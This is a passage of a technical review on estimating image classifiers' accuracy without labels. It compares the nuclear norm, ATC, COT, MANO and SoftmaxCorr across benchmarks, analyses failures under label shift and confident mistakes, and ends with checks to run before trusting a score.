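The scores probably rank the models in the same order, since their values of ρ match closely on four datasets, though even equal values would not prove it. All four scores probably reflect how large or confident each network's outputs are. If so, dispersity adds little, because reasonably accurate models spread their predictions evenly over ten balanced classes.

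### Label smoothing and other training recipes

Differences in calibration may come from training recipes. Label smoothing, a common part of these recipes, trains the network towards slightly uncertain targets. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network that matched these targets on a balanced test set would score about 0.90, while an equally accurate network with fully certain predictions would score 1.

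At the temperature of 0.4 that Deng and colleagues chose in 2023, the probability of 0.9001 becomes more than 0.999999, because sharpening almost eliminates the 999 tiny probabilities. Label smoothing could therefore distort a ranking based on plain softmax outputs much more than one based on sharpened outputs, at least for images that are easy for the network to classify.

Label smoothing may explain the low values on ImageNet, but this is conjecture. The 109 torchvision models were trained with different recipes, and Wilson and colleagues found that weight norms related to accuracy in opposite ways for torchvision's older and current weights. Training recipes can therefore affect a ranking based on weight norms, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues separate the nuclear norm's results by recipe.

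In the closest experiment, Yu and colleagues used PACS to compare ordinary training (ERM) with four training methods meant to improve accuracy under shift, training a separate pool of models with each of the four.

| Training method | ρ of nuclear norm | Average ρ of all ten estimators |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.769 | 0.553 |
| RSC | 0.762 | 0.595 |
| Mixup | 0.758 | 0.620 |
| SWAD | 0.730 | 0.569 |
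| CORAL | 0.719 | 0.569 |

The nuclear norm does slightly worse with all four methods, while the average of the ten estimators does slightly better. Mixup is the most relevant to label smoothing because it trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. It barely changes the nuclear norm's ρ. But every model in that pool used Mixup, so the experiment does not show what happens when only some models use it, which is when different lines would matter.

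Other training choices had larger effects on some estimators. COT rose from 0.498 with ERM to 0.804 with Mixup, and the *MANO* score rose from 0.489 with ERM to 0.788 with RSC.

Yu and colleagues also varied pretraining on PACS, but only for the four best estimators. Some models started from supervised pretraining, some from MoCo, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture, and some from CLIP. ATC, COTT and neighbourhood invariance did better with MoCo than with supervised pretraining, and better still with CLIP, while agreement did best with supervised pretraining. Yu and colleagues suggest that models pretrained without class labels are less overconfident, but they did not test this, and neighbourhood invariance, which also improved, does not use confidence.

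Yu and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 covers more of the estimators. Most had a lower ρ among the ViT-B/16 models, with ATC the exception. They conclude that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because it includes only two networks, and a transformer and a convolutional network differ in much more than size.

### Why Deng and colleagues find much higher correlations

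Deng and colleagues rank 180 ImageNet models from TIMM (another public library) and 90 vision-language models such as CLIP. The table compares their ρ values with those in the benchmark.

| Dataset | Nuclear norm, Yu | Nuclear norm, Deng | ATC, Yu | ATC, Deng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.260 | 0.939 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet sketches | 0.500 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.325 | 0.942 | 0.742 | 0.950 |
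| ObjectNet | 0.674 | 0.952 | 0.794 | 0.962 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.135 | 0.839 | 0.503 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.526 | 0.879 | 0.717 | 0.992 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.318 | 0.727 | 0.706 | 0.949 |
| DomainNet | 0.563 | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.706 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.632 | 0.772 | 0.296 | 0.111 |
| iWildCam | 0.103 | 0.876 | 0.669 | 0.835 |

The nuclear norm does better in the 2025 study on every dataset in the table. Neither paper discusses the gap, but differences between the model pools may explain it. Models are easier to rank when their accuracies differ more, and a pool that mixes specialised classifiers with vision-language models probably has a wide range of accuracies. A difference in softmax temperature could also contribute. For iWildCam, part of the gap may come from the performance measure, since Deng and colleagues use macro-F1, which gives rare and common animals equal weight. Evenly spread predictions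 are more likely to improve macro-F1 than plain accuracy.

The nuclear norm has the best average in the 2025 comparison, ahead of COT (0.848), SoftmaxCorr (0.845) and ATC (0.760). The average weights three groups of datasets equally, and the nuclear norm leads in only one of them, which contains Camelyon17, DomainNet and iWildCam. On the six ImageNet sets, it averages 0.935, just below ATC (0.942) and SoftmaxCorr (0.949). ATC does very poorly on some other sets, such as CIFAR-10 images with strong noise, where it reaches 0.220 and the nuclear norm reaches 0.939.

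SoftmaxCorr also combines confidence and dispersity. It is the cosine similarity between PᵀP/n and a diagonal matrix of expected class proportions. It is highest when predictions are certain and their class proportions match the expected ones. Deng and colleagues estimate the expected proportions with a large vision-language model, so SoftmaxCorr uses information that the nuclear norm does not.

*What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024) tests certainty and diversity separately. On one version of ImageNet-V2, ρ was 0.619 for certainty, 0.551 for diversity and 0.921 for SoftmaxCorr, which combines them. On ImageNet-R the values were 0.851, 0.743 and 0.951. Dispersity can therefore help to rank models, even though it seems to add little in the CIFAR-10 pool of Yu and colleagues. SoftmaxCorr's correlation dropped when the study kept only 1% of each test set, but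 it was stable at 10% and above.

A developer cannot know in advance which study's pool is more like their own. If the candidates have similar accuracies, it is safer to assume the lower figure, because small differences between the candidates' lines matter most in that case.

### Judging a ranking by its best models

Yu and colleagues use ρ rather than R² because someone choosing a model needs the score to rank models correctly, and it can do that without being linearly related to accuracy. Their three examples in the first section show that R² can mislead about the ranking. But ρ gives errors among the worst models the same weight as errors among the best, and only the best models matter for the choice.

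They therefore suggest also measuring the share of the predicted top 10% of models that really belong to the top 10%, and ρ among the predicted top 10% only. For the *MANO* score on ImageNet-A, where most models do poorly, ρ over all models is 0.417 in this analysis, although the main results list 0.209. Yet 9 of the predicted top 11 models are really in the top 11, and ρ among those predicted 11 is 0.927. ATC, in contrast, has an overall ρ of 0.952 on one part of NICO++ but only 0.455 among its top ten. The analysis does not include the nuclear norm, so we can't tell from the nuclear norm's low ρ on ImageNet-A whether it could find the best models there.

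### Source accuracy as a baseline

The benchmark's ten estimators do not include plain source accuracy, which anyone able to compute ATC already has. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of 48 models with four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. On PACS, ρ was 0.73 for source accuracy, 0.72 for ALine-D, 0.66 for entropy on the target data and 0.58 for ATC. The order was the same on Office-Home and DomainNet. The study does not test the nuclear norm, and it mainly promotes a new score based on the networks' internal circuits. But its results show that source accuracy is a strong, simple baseline that a label-free score has to beat.

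Domain adaptation allows a direct comparison between source accuracy and the nuclear norm. Developers train a classifier on labelled source images and unlabelled target images, then have to choose among many saved versions, or checkpoints, without target labels. In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) compared scores for making this choice on 1,000,000 checkpoints from ten adaptation methods, with 100 settings each, on 31 pairs of domains. All checkpoints for a given pair share one basic architecture, so the differences between them come from training.

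Musgrave and colleagues use a weighted version of ρ that emphasises checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy. In one of their examples, ordinary ρ for entropy was 0.845, but weighted ρ was 0.247 because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same score. The next table gives weighted ρ averaged over the 18 pairs of domains in Office-31 and Office-Home.

| Checkpoints | Nuclear norm of target predictions | Entropy of target predictions | Source validation accuracy |
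|---|---|---|---|
| All ten methods | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.867 |
| ATDOC only | 0.924 | 0.684 | 0.895 |
| BNM only | 0.432 | 0.396 | 0.872 |

The nuclear norm beats entropy in every row, but source accuracy is far better overall. Of the three cases, the norm beats source accuracy only on ATDOC, which trains on provisional labels taken from similar images. BNM, the method of Cui and colleagues, maximises the nuclear norm during training, and the low value for its checkpoints supports the earlier suspicion that the norm predicts accuracy poorly once a model has been trained to raise it. The norm did even worse (0.381) on checkpoints from BSP, a method with a different objective, so such training is not the only cause of failure.

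On DomainNet126, a subset of DomainNet, source accuracy ordered most checkpoints correctly but often ranked the unadapted classifier first. Adaptation can improve target accuracy while slightly lowering source accuracy. The nuclear norm was the best of the scores tested on this dataset and on a pair of handwritten-digit collections.

Choosing among ATDOC checkpoints by nuclear norm gave an average target accuracy of 64.5%, 1.7 percentage points below choosing with the true labels. The best combination of adaptation method and score reached 68.6%. It used MCC instead of ATDOC, and a score that compares predicted classes with clusters of features.

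## When the score misleads, how it shows, and what can be done

A perfect classifier can get a lower nuclear norm score than one that guesses at random. Suppose a test set has four classes, one with 70% of the images and three with 10% each. When a classifier is fully confident in every prediction, its score is Σ√(q_j/k), where k is the number of classes and q_j is the share of images predicted as class j. This is highest when the predicted shares are equal, whatever the true shares are. A classifier that gets every image right therefore scores (√0.7 + 3√0.1)/2 ≈ 0.89, while one that assigns a random quarter of the images to each class scores 1, with an expected accuracy of 25%.

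### How much label shift the score tolerates

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance with a ViT on the 19 corruptions of ImageNet-C, at the second of five severity levels. They made the class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest, and compared the results with the line fitted to balanced test sets. The imbalance ratio is the size of the rarest class divided by that of the most common. The nuclear norm remained usable at ratios of 0.4 and above. At 0.2 and below, it and mutual information became unreliable, while ATC was steadier. They report these results as scatter plots for one model, without errors in percentage points.

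Mild class imbalance probably does little harm because it barely lowers the score of a perfect and fully certain classifier. With many classes whose sizes decline exponentially, that score is approximately 2(1 − √m)/√((1 − m) log(1/m)), where m is the ratio of the smallest class size to the largest.

| Imbalance ratio m | Score of a perfect classifier |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0.997 |
| 0.4 | 0.991 |
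| 0.2 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 |

Suppose an ordinary classifier's score of 0.90 falls in the same proportion. With the invented line from the earlier worked example, a ratio of 0.4 lowers the estimated accuracy from 84% to 83%, and a ratio of 0.1 lowers it to 76%, although the true accuracy has not changed. ATC avoids this problem because it counts confident predictions regardless of class.

Label shift shows up as uneven predicted class shares while confidence stays high. The same pattern appears when a classifier wrongly puts most images in a few classes, so telling the two apart requires outside knowledge, for example that a wildlife camera stands in a forest with many deer and few foxes.

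### Replacing equal shares with expected ones

Deng and colleagues study a variant of the norm for severe class imbalance and suggest comparing the predictions with a known class distribution instead of a uniform one. This change is simple for mutual information. The entropy of the average row of P equals log k minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that row and the uniform distribution, so developers can replace the uniform distribution with the expected class distribution.

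Something similar is possible for the nuclear norm. If π_j is the expected share of class j, one can multiply column j of P by √π_j, take the nuclear norm and divide it by √n. This is an illustration, not Deng and colleagues' formula. If every prediction puts all its probability on one class, the result is Σ√(q_j π_j), where q_j is the predicted share of class j. This sum reaches 1 only when the predicted shares match the expected ones. With equal expected shares and at least as many images as classes, the adjusted score equals the ordinary one. The table shows both scores for the 70/10/10/10 test set.

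| Certain predictions | Expected accuracy | Ordinary score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 0.89 | 1 |
| All in the common class | 70% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| A random quarter in each class | 25% | 1 | 0.89 |

The weighting ranks the perfect classifier first, but it still ranks random guessing above always predicting the common class, because the class shares don't show which images belong to which class.

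Developers who do not know the class shares can try to estimate them. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) describes two established methods and proposes a new one, LEIP. The confusion-matrix method uses labelled source data to find how often the classifier predicts each class for images of each true class. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the classifier predicts pneumonia for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If it now predicts pneumonia for 45% of patients, the true share with pneumonia, π, must satisfy 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.45, so π is 50%.

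Expectation–maximisation (EM) takes the source shares as its first estimate. It multiplies each predicted probability by the class's current estimated share divided by its source share, then rescales each row to add up to one. The average of the adjusted rows becomes the next estimate, and EM repeats these steps until the estimate settles. If two classes were equally common in the source data and the current estimate is 80% and 20%, a probability of 0.6 for the first class becomes (0.6 × 1.6)/(0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 0.86. EM did better than the confusion-matrix method in earlier comparisons when developers first recalibrated the outputs, but it needs correct probabilities for all classes.

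LEIP only needs the top class to be right after the adjustment. It works in four steps:

1. Count the predicted classes among the most confident images.
2. Go through the other images from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction to the class shares counted so far.
3. Add each image's new top class to the count before moving to the next image.
4. Use the final shares to adjust all the predictions once more, and count the classes again.

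The size of the confident group depends on recall, the fraction of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly. If the lowest recall of any class on the source data is 80%, LEIP starts with the most confident 80% of the test images. Their labels are all correct only if every mistake falls among the other 20%. Zhang and colleagues report that LEIP consistently beat EM on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

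All three methods assume that images within each class look as they did in training. If clinics have instead started to refer patients because of a shadow on the X-ray, the confusion-matrix method still gives 50%, while the true share of pneumonia is 22.5%. Blur and fog also break the assumption, because they change which classes the classifier confuses. Where the assumption holds, developers hardly need the nuclear norm, because they can estimate accuracy by weighting each class's recall by its estimated share, as in the earlier calculation of 85% for the epidemic. A corrected norm is therefore most useful when the class shares come from a source other than the classifier, such as hospital records.

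### Test sets with only one class

Label shift is most extreme when every test image belongs to the same class. This happens in the three subpopulation datasets that Yu and colleagues use, where each task has two classes but the test group contains only one. The Waterbirds group has 642 pictures of waterbirds on land backgrounds, the CelebA group has 180 pictures of blond men, and the CheXpert group has 661 chest X-rays of ill white women.

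If a classifier is certain of every prediction and has accuracy a, it puts a share a of the images in the right class and 1 − a in the wrong one. The score is then

S = (√a + √(1 − a))/√2.

If every prediction instead gives its chosen class a probability c, the score becomes

S = √((c² + (1 − c)² + 2(2c − 1)√(a(1 − a)))/2).

| Accuracy a | S, certain predictions | S, c = 0.9 | S, c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
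| 0% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

With two classes, the score rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls, so a model that is 20% accurate gets the same score as one that is 80% accurate. Among equally confident models, ρ would be 1 if all of them were below 50% and −1 if all were above it. With more classes, the score peaks at a lower accuracy, which is 1/k for k classes if the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones.

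The nuclear norm's ρ values on these groups, from 0.327 on CheXpert to 0.498 on CelebA, could arise if most models were below 50% accuracy and a few were above it. They could also arise from differences in confidence. For example, a model with 20% accuracy and c = 0.9 scores 0.85, while one with 40% accuracy and c = 0.7 scores 0.70. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

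The results for confidence optimal transport (COT) fit the one-class explanation more clearly. COT assigns the test images to classes in the source proportions. If the group's class has a source share of π and the predictions are certain, COT estimates accuracy as 1 − |a − π|, which falls as the true accuracy a rises above π. Its ρ values on the three datasets are −0.960, −0.922 and −0.786, about what we would expect if most models had an accuracy above π.

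Chance also makes the nuclear norm's ρ values uncertain. Each ρ comes from 30 models, and a score unrelated to accuracy would produce a ρ at least as far from zero as 0.327 about 8% of the time, even if the models were independent. The ranking by accuracy is uncertain too, because an accuracy near 50% on 180 images has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues instead attribute the failures on these datasets to misleading cues. To test this, they computed ρ separately for each of the seven classes of PACS, which gives one-class test sets without such a cue. ATC's ρ ranged from 0.737 to 0.878 on these sets, compared with at most 0.392 on the three subpopulation datasets. This is good evidence that misleading cues, rather than the lack of other classes, cause ATC's failure. The test left out the nuclear norm because it included only estimators that do not need a variety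 of classes, so both causes remain plausible for the norm.

The score is risky to use on small groups whose class proportions nobody has checked, such as the images from one camera or one clinic. A group known to contain a single class doesn't need the score, because its labels are already known and the correct predictions can be counted.

### Confident mistakes

The score can also fail on balanced test sets, because misleading cues can make a network confident in wrong predictions. Suppose a network tells waterbirds from landbirds by the difference between two logits, to which the background contributes 4 and the bird itself 1. For a waterbird over water, the difference is 5, and the network predicts a waterbird with probability 0.993. For a waterbird over land, the background contributes −4, so the difference is −3, and the network predicts a landbird with probability 0.953. At the temperature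 of 0.4 that Deng and colleagues use, both probabilities exceed 0.999.

If the test set has equal numbers of waterbirds over land and landbirds over water, this network gets every image wrong, but its score is close to 1 because the predictions are still confident and balanced.

A network can make confident mistakes even without a misleading background. *MANO* gives the example of a network trained on the Latin alphabet and tested on Cyrillic. The Cyrillic В looks like a Latin B but is a different letter, so the network is likely to assign a high probability to the wrong class.

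Only labels, or a method that uses something other than confidence, can reveal such mistakes. Test-time adaptation makes them harder to detect. It updates a network on unlabelled test images, often by making its predictions more confident, and *MANO* warns that confidence may no longer be informative afterwards.

### How *MANO* reduces the effect of errors in the logits

*MANO* replaces the nuclear norm and, for some test sets, also the softmax. The softmax magnifies errors because it exponentiates the logits, so an error ε added to a logit q multiplies exp(q) by exp(ε). This factor is 7.4 for an error of 2 and 55 for an error of 4.

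The exponential is the infinite sum 1 + q + q²/2 + q³/6 + …, and *MANO* sometimes keeps only the first three terms. It then divides each result by the row's total so that the numbers add up to one, as with the softmax. In the table, the correct logits are 3, 1 and 0, and the second row adds an error of 4 to the middle logit.

| Logits | Softmax | Truncated exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.71, 0.21, 0.08 |
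| 3, 5, 0 | 0.12, 0.88, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.66, 0.04 |

The error changes the predicted class in both versions, but the truncated version assigns 0.66 to the wrong class instead of 0.88. However, it is also less confident when the logits are correct. In practice, *MANO* also subtracts the smallest value in each row before dividing, which raises the 0.66 to 0.70.

The truncated exponential is lowest at q = −1 and rises again below that, so it can change the order of the classes. For example, a logit of −5 gets the same value as a logit of 3. *MANO*'s score does not use that order, and *MANO* treats a large logit of either sign as evidence that the image lies far from a boundary.

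*MANO* chooses between the two versions by computing Φ, the average of −log p over all images and classes, where p is the softmax probability. Φ is high for confident networks because they give most classes tiny probabilities. It uses the softmax if Φ is above 5 and the truncated exponential otherwise. The rule therefore helps with networks that are unsure and often wrong. A network that is confident and often wrong keeps the softmax, and *MANO* acknowledges in its appendix that no normalisation can really fix that case.

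R² is also sensitive to the threshold of 5. With a ResNet18, lowering it to 3 reduced R² on PACS from 0.827 to 0.541, and raising it to 7 reduced R² on Office-Home from 0.926 to 0.777. Both datasets are benchmarks used to evaluate the method. Φ is never below log k, so with 149 or more classes it always exceeds 5 and the rule always selects the softmax. *MANO* nevertheless reports Φ values of 5 or less under natural shift, including on the cell images of RxRx1, which have 1,139 classes. The code may compute Φ differently from the formula.

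The last step combines the normalised entries Q_ij into a single number,

S = ((1/(nk)) Σ Q_ij⁴)^(1/4).

This score is an L_p norm with p = 4, scaled by the size of the matrix. The fourth power gives most of the weight to the largest entries. With p = 1, every matrix would get the same score because each row adds up to one. With p = 2 and the softmax, the score would equal the nuclear norm score's confidence factor, divided by √k. Results on five datasets varied little for p between 2 and 5.

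*MANO* proves that the score is a measure of average uncertainty. For p = 4, the Tsallis entropy of a row is H = (1 − Σ Q_ij⁴)/12, which is 0 for a certain prediction and highest for a uniform one. If H̄ is the average over all rows, then

S⁴ = (1 − 12H̄)/k.

The score falls whenever H̄ rises. The identity alone does not link the score to accuracy.

### *MANO* against the nuclear norm

The main comparison follows ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2 across the test sets of 12 benchmarks. The table gives R² averaged over the three networks.

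| Type of shift | Benchmark | Nuclear norm | *MANO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic | CIFAR-100 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic | TinyImageNet | 0.968 | 0.980 |
| Synthetic | ImageNet | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-13 | 0.985 | 0.993 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-30 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| Subpopulation | Living-17 | 0.964 | 0.972 |
| Subpopulation | Nonliving-26 | 0.962 | 0.977 |
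| Natural | PACS | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Natural | Office-Home | 0.730 | 0.854 |
| Natural | DomainNet | 0.805 | 0.899 |
| Natural | RxRx1 | 0.877 | 0.977 |

*MANO* does better on all 12 benchmarks, but its lead on the synthetic and subpopulation ones is at most 0.019. None of these benchmarks has the misleading cues found in CelebA. Under natural shift, the average rises from 0.76 to 0.91. COT comes close there, with 0.857 on PACS and 0.894 on DomainNet.

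On PACS, the gain comes from the normalisation rather than the L_p norm. With a ResNet18 and the softmax, *MANO* reached an R² of 0.541, below the nuclear norm's 0.609. With *MANO*'s normalisation, the nuclear norm's R² rose to 0.851, slightly above *MANO*'s 0.827. The nuclear norm also improved on Office-Home, from 0.692 to 0.826. The Office-Home result is hard to reconcile with the threshold test. At a threshold of 5, Office-Home appears to keep the softmax, so the normalisation should have changed nothing.

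*MANO*'s lead over the nuclear norm is less consistent for newer designs. The paper also reports results for a ViT and a ConvNeXt on six of the benchmarks. Its score beat the nuclear norm in five of six cases for the ViT but in only three of six for the ConvNeXt. Over all 12 cases, the average R² is 0.910 for *MANO*, 0.882 for the nuclear norm and 0.918 for plain average confidence.

*MANO* does worse than the nuclear norm at ranking different architectures on a single test set. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, its ρ is lower on 19 of the 29 datasets and higher on nine. On ImageNet-C, *MANO* has a ρ of 0.453, compared with 0.596 for the nuclear norm. On the satellite images of FMoW, the values are −0.305 and 0.716, so the model with the highest *MANO* score would tend to be a poor one.

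The switch between normalisations may contribute to this. FMoW has 62 classes, few enough for some models to fall below the threshold and others above it. Two similar models on opposite sides of the threshold would then get scores on different scales. Yu and colleagues do not test this explanation. If the code follows the published formula, the switch cannot explain *MANO*'s ρ of −0.356 on RxRx1, which has so many classes that the formula selects softmax for every model.

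### Checks before trusting a score

1. Compare the predicted class shares with the expected ones. Accuracy cannot exceed Σ min(q_j, π_j), so a classifier that predicts four classes equally often on a 70/10/10/10 test set is at most 55% accurate, whatever its score. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* links such mismatches to overestimates of accuracy by confidence-based methods. Matching shares are not proof of accuracy.

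2. Label a small random sample. If the estimated accuracy is 85% but only 30 of 50 random images turn out to be correct, the estimate is almost certainly too high. A second sample, taken from predictions with a confidence above 0.95, tests directly for confident mistakes. A calibrated classifier would make at most two or three errors in 50 such images on average, so ten errors are a clear warning. If a misleading cue is likely to fail for some group, that group needs its own sample.

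3. Compute a second estimate that uses different information. *MANO* and average confidence depend on the same outputs as the nuclear norm, so confident mistakes affect all of them. The GdScore of Xie and colleagues has the same weakness, because it takes confident predictions as correct labels. Agreement with another model or stability under small changes to the image is a better check, although two models with the same design and training data can make the same mistakes. If the estimates differ by more than their usual errors, the next step is to label more images, not to average the two.
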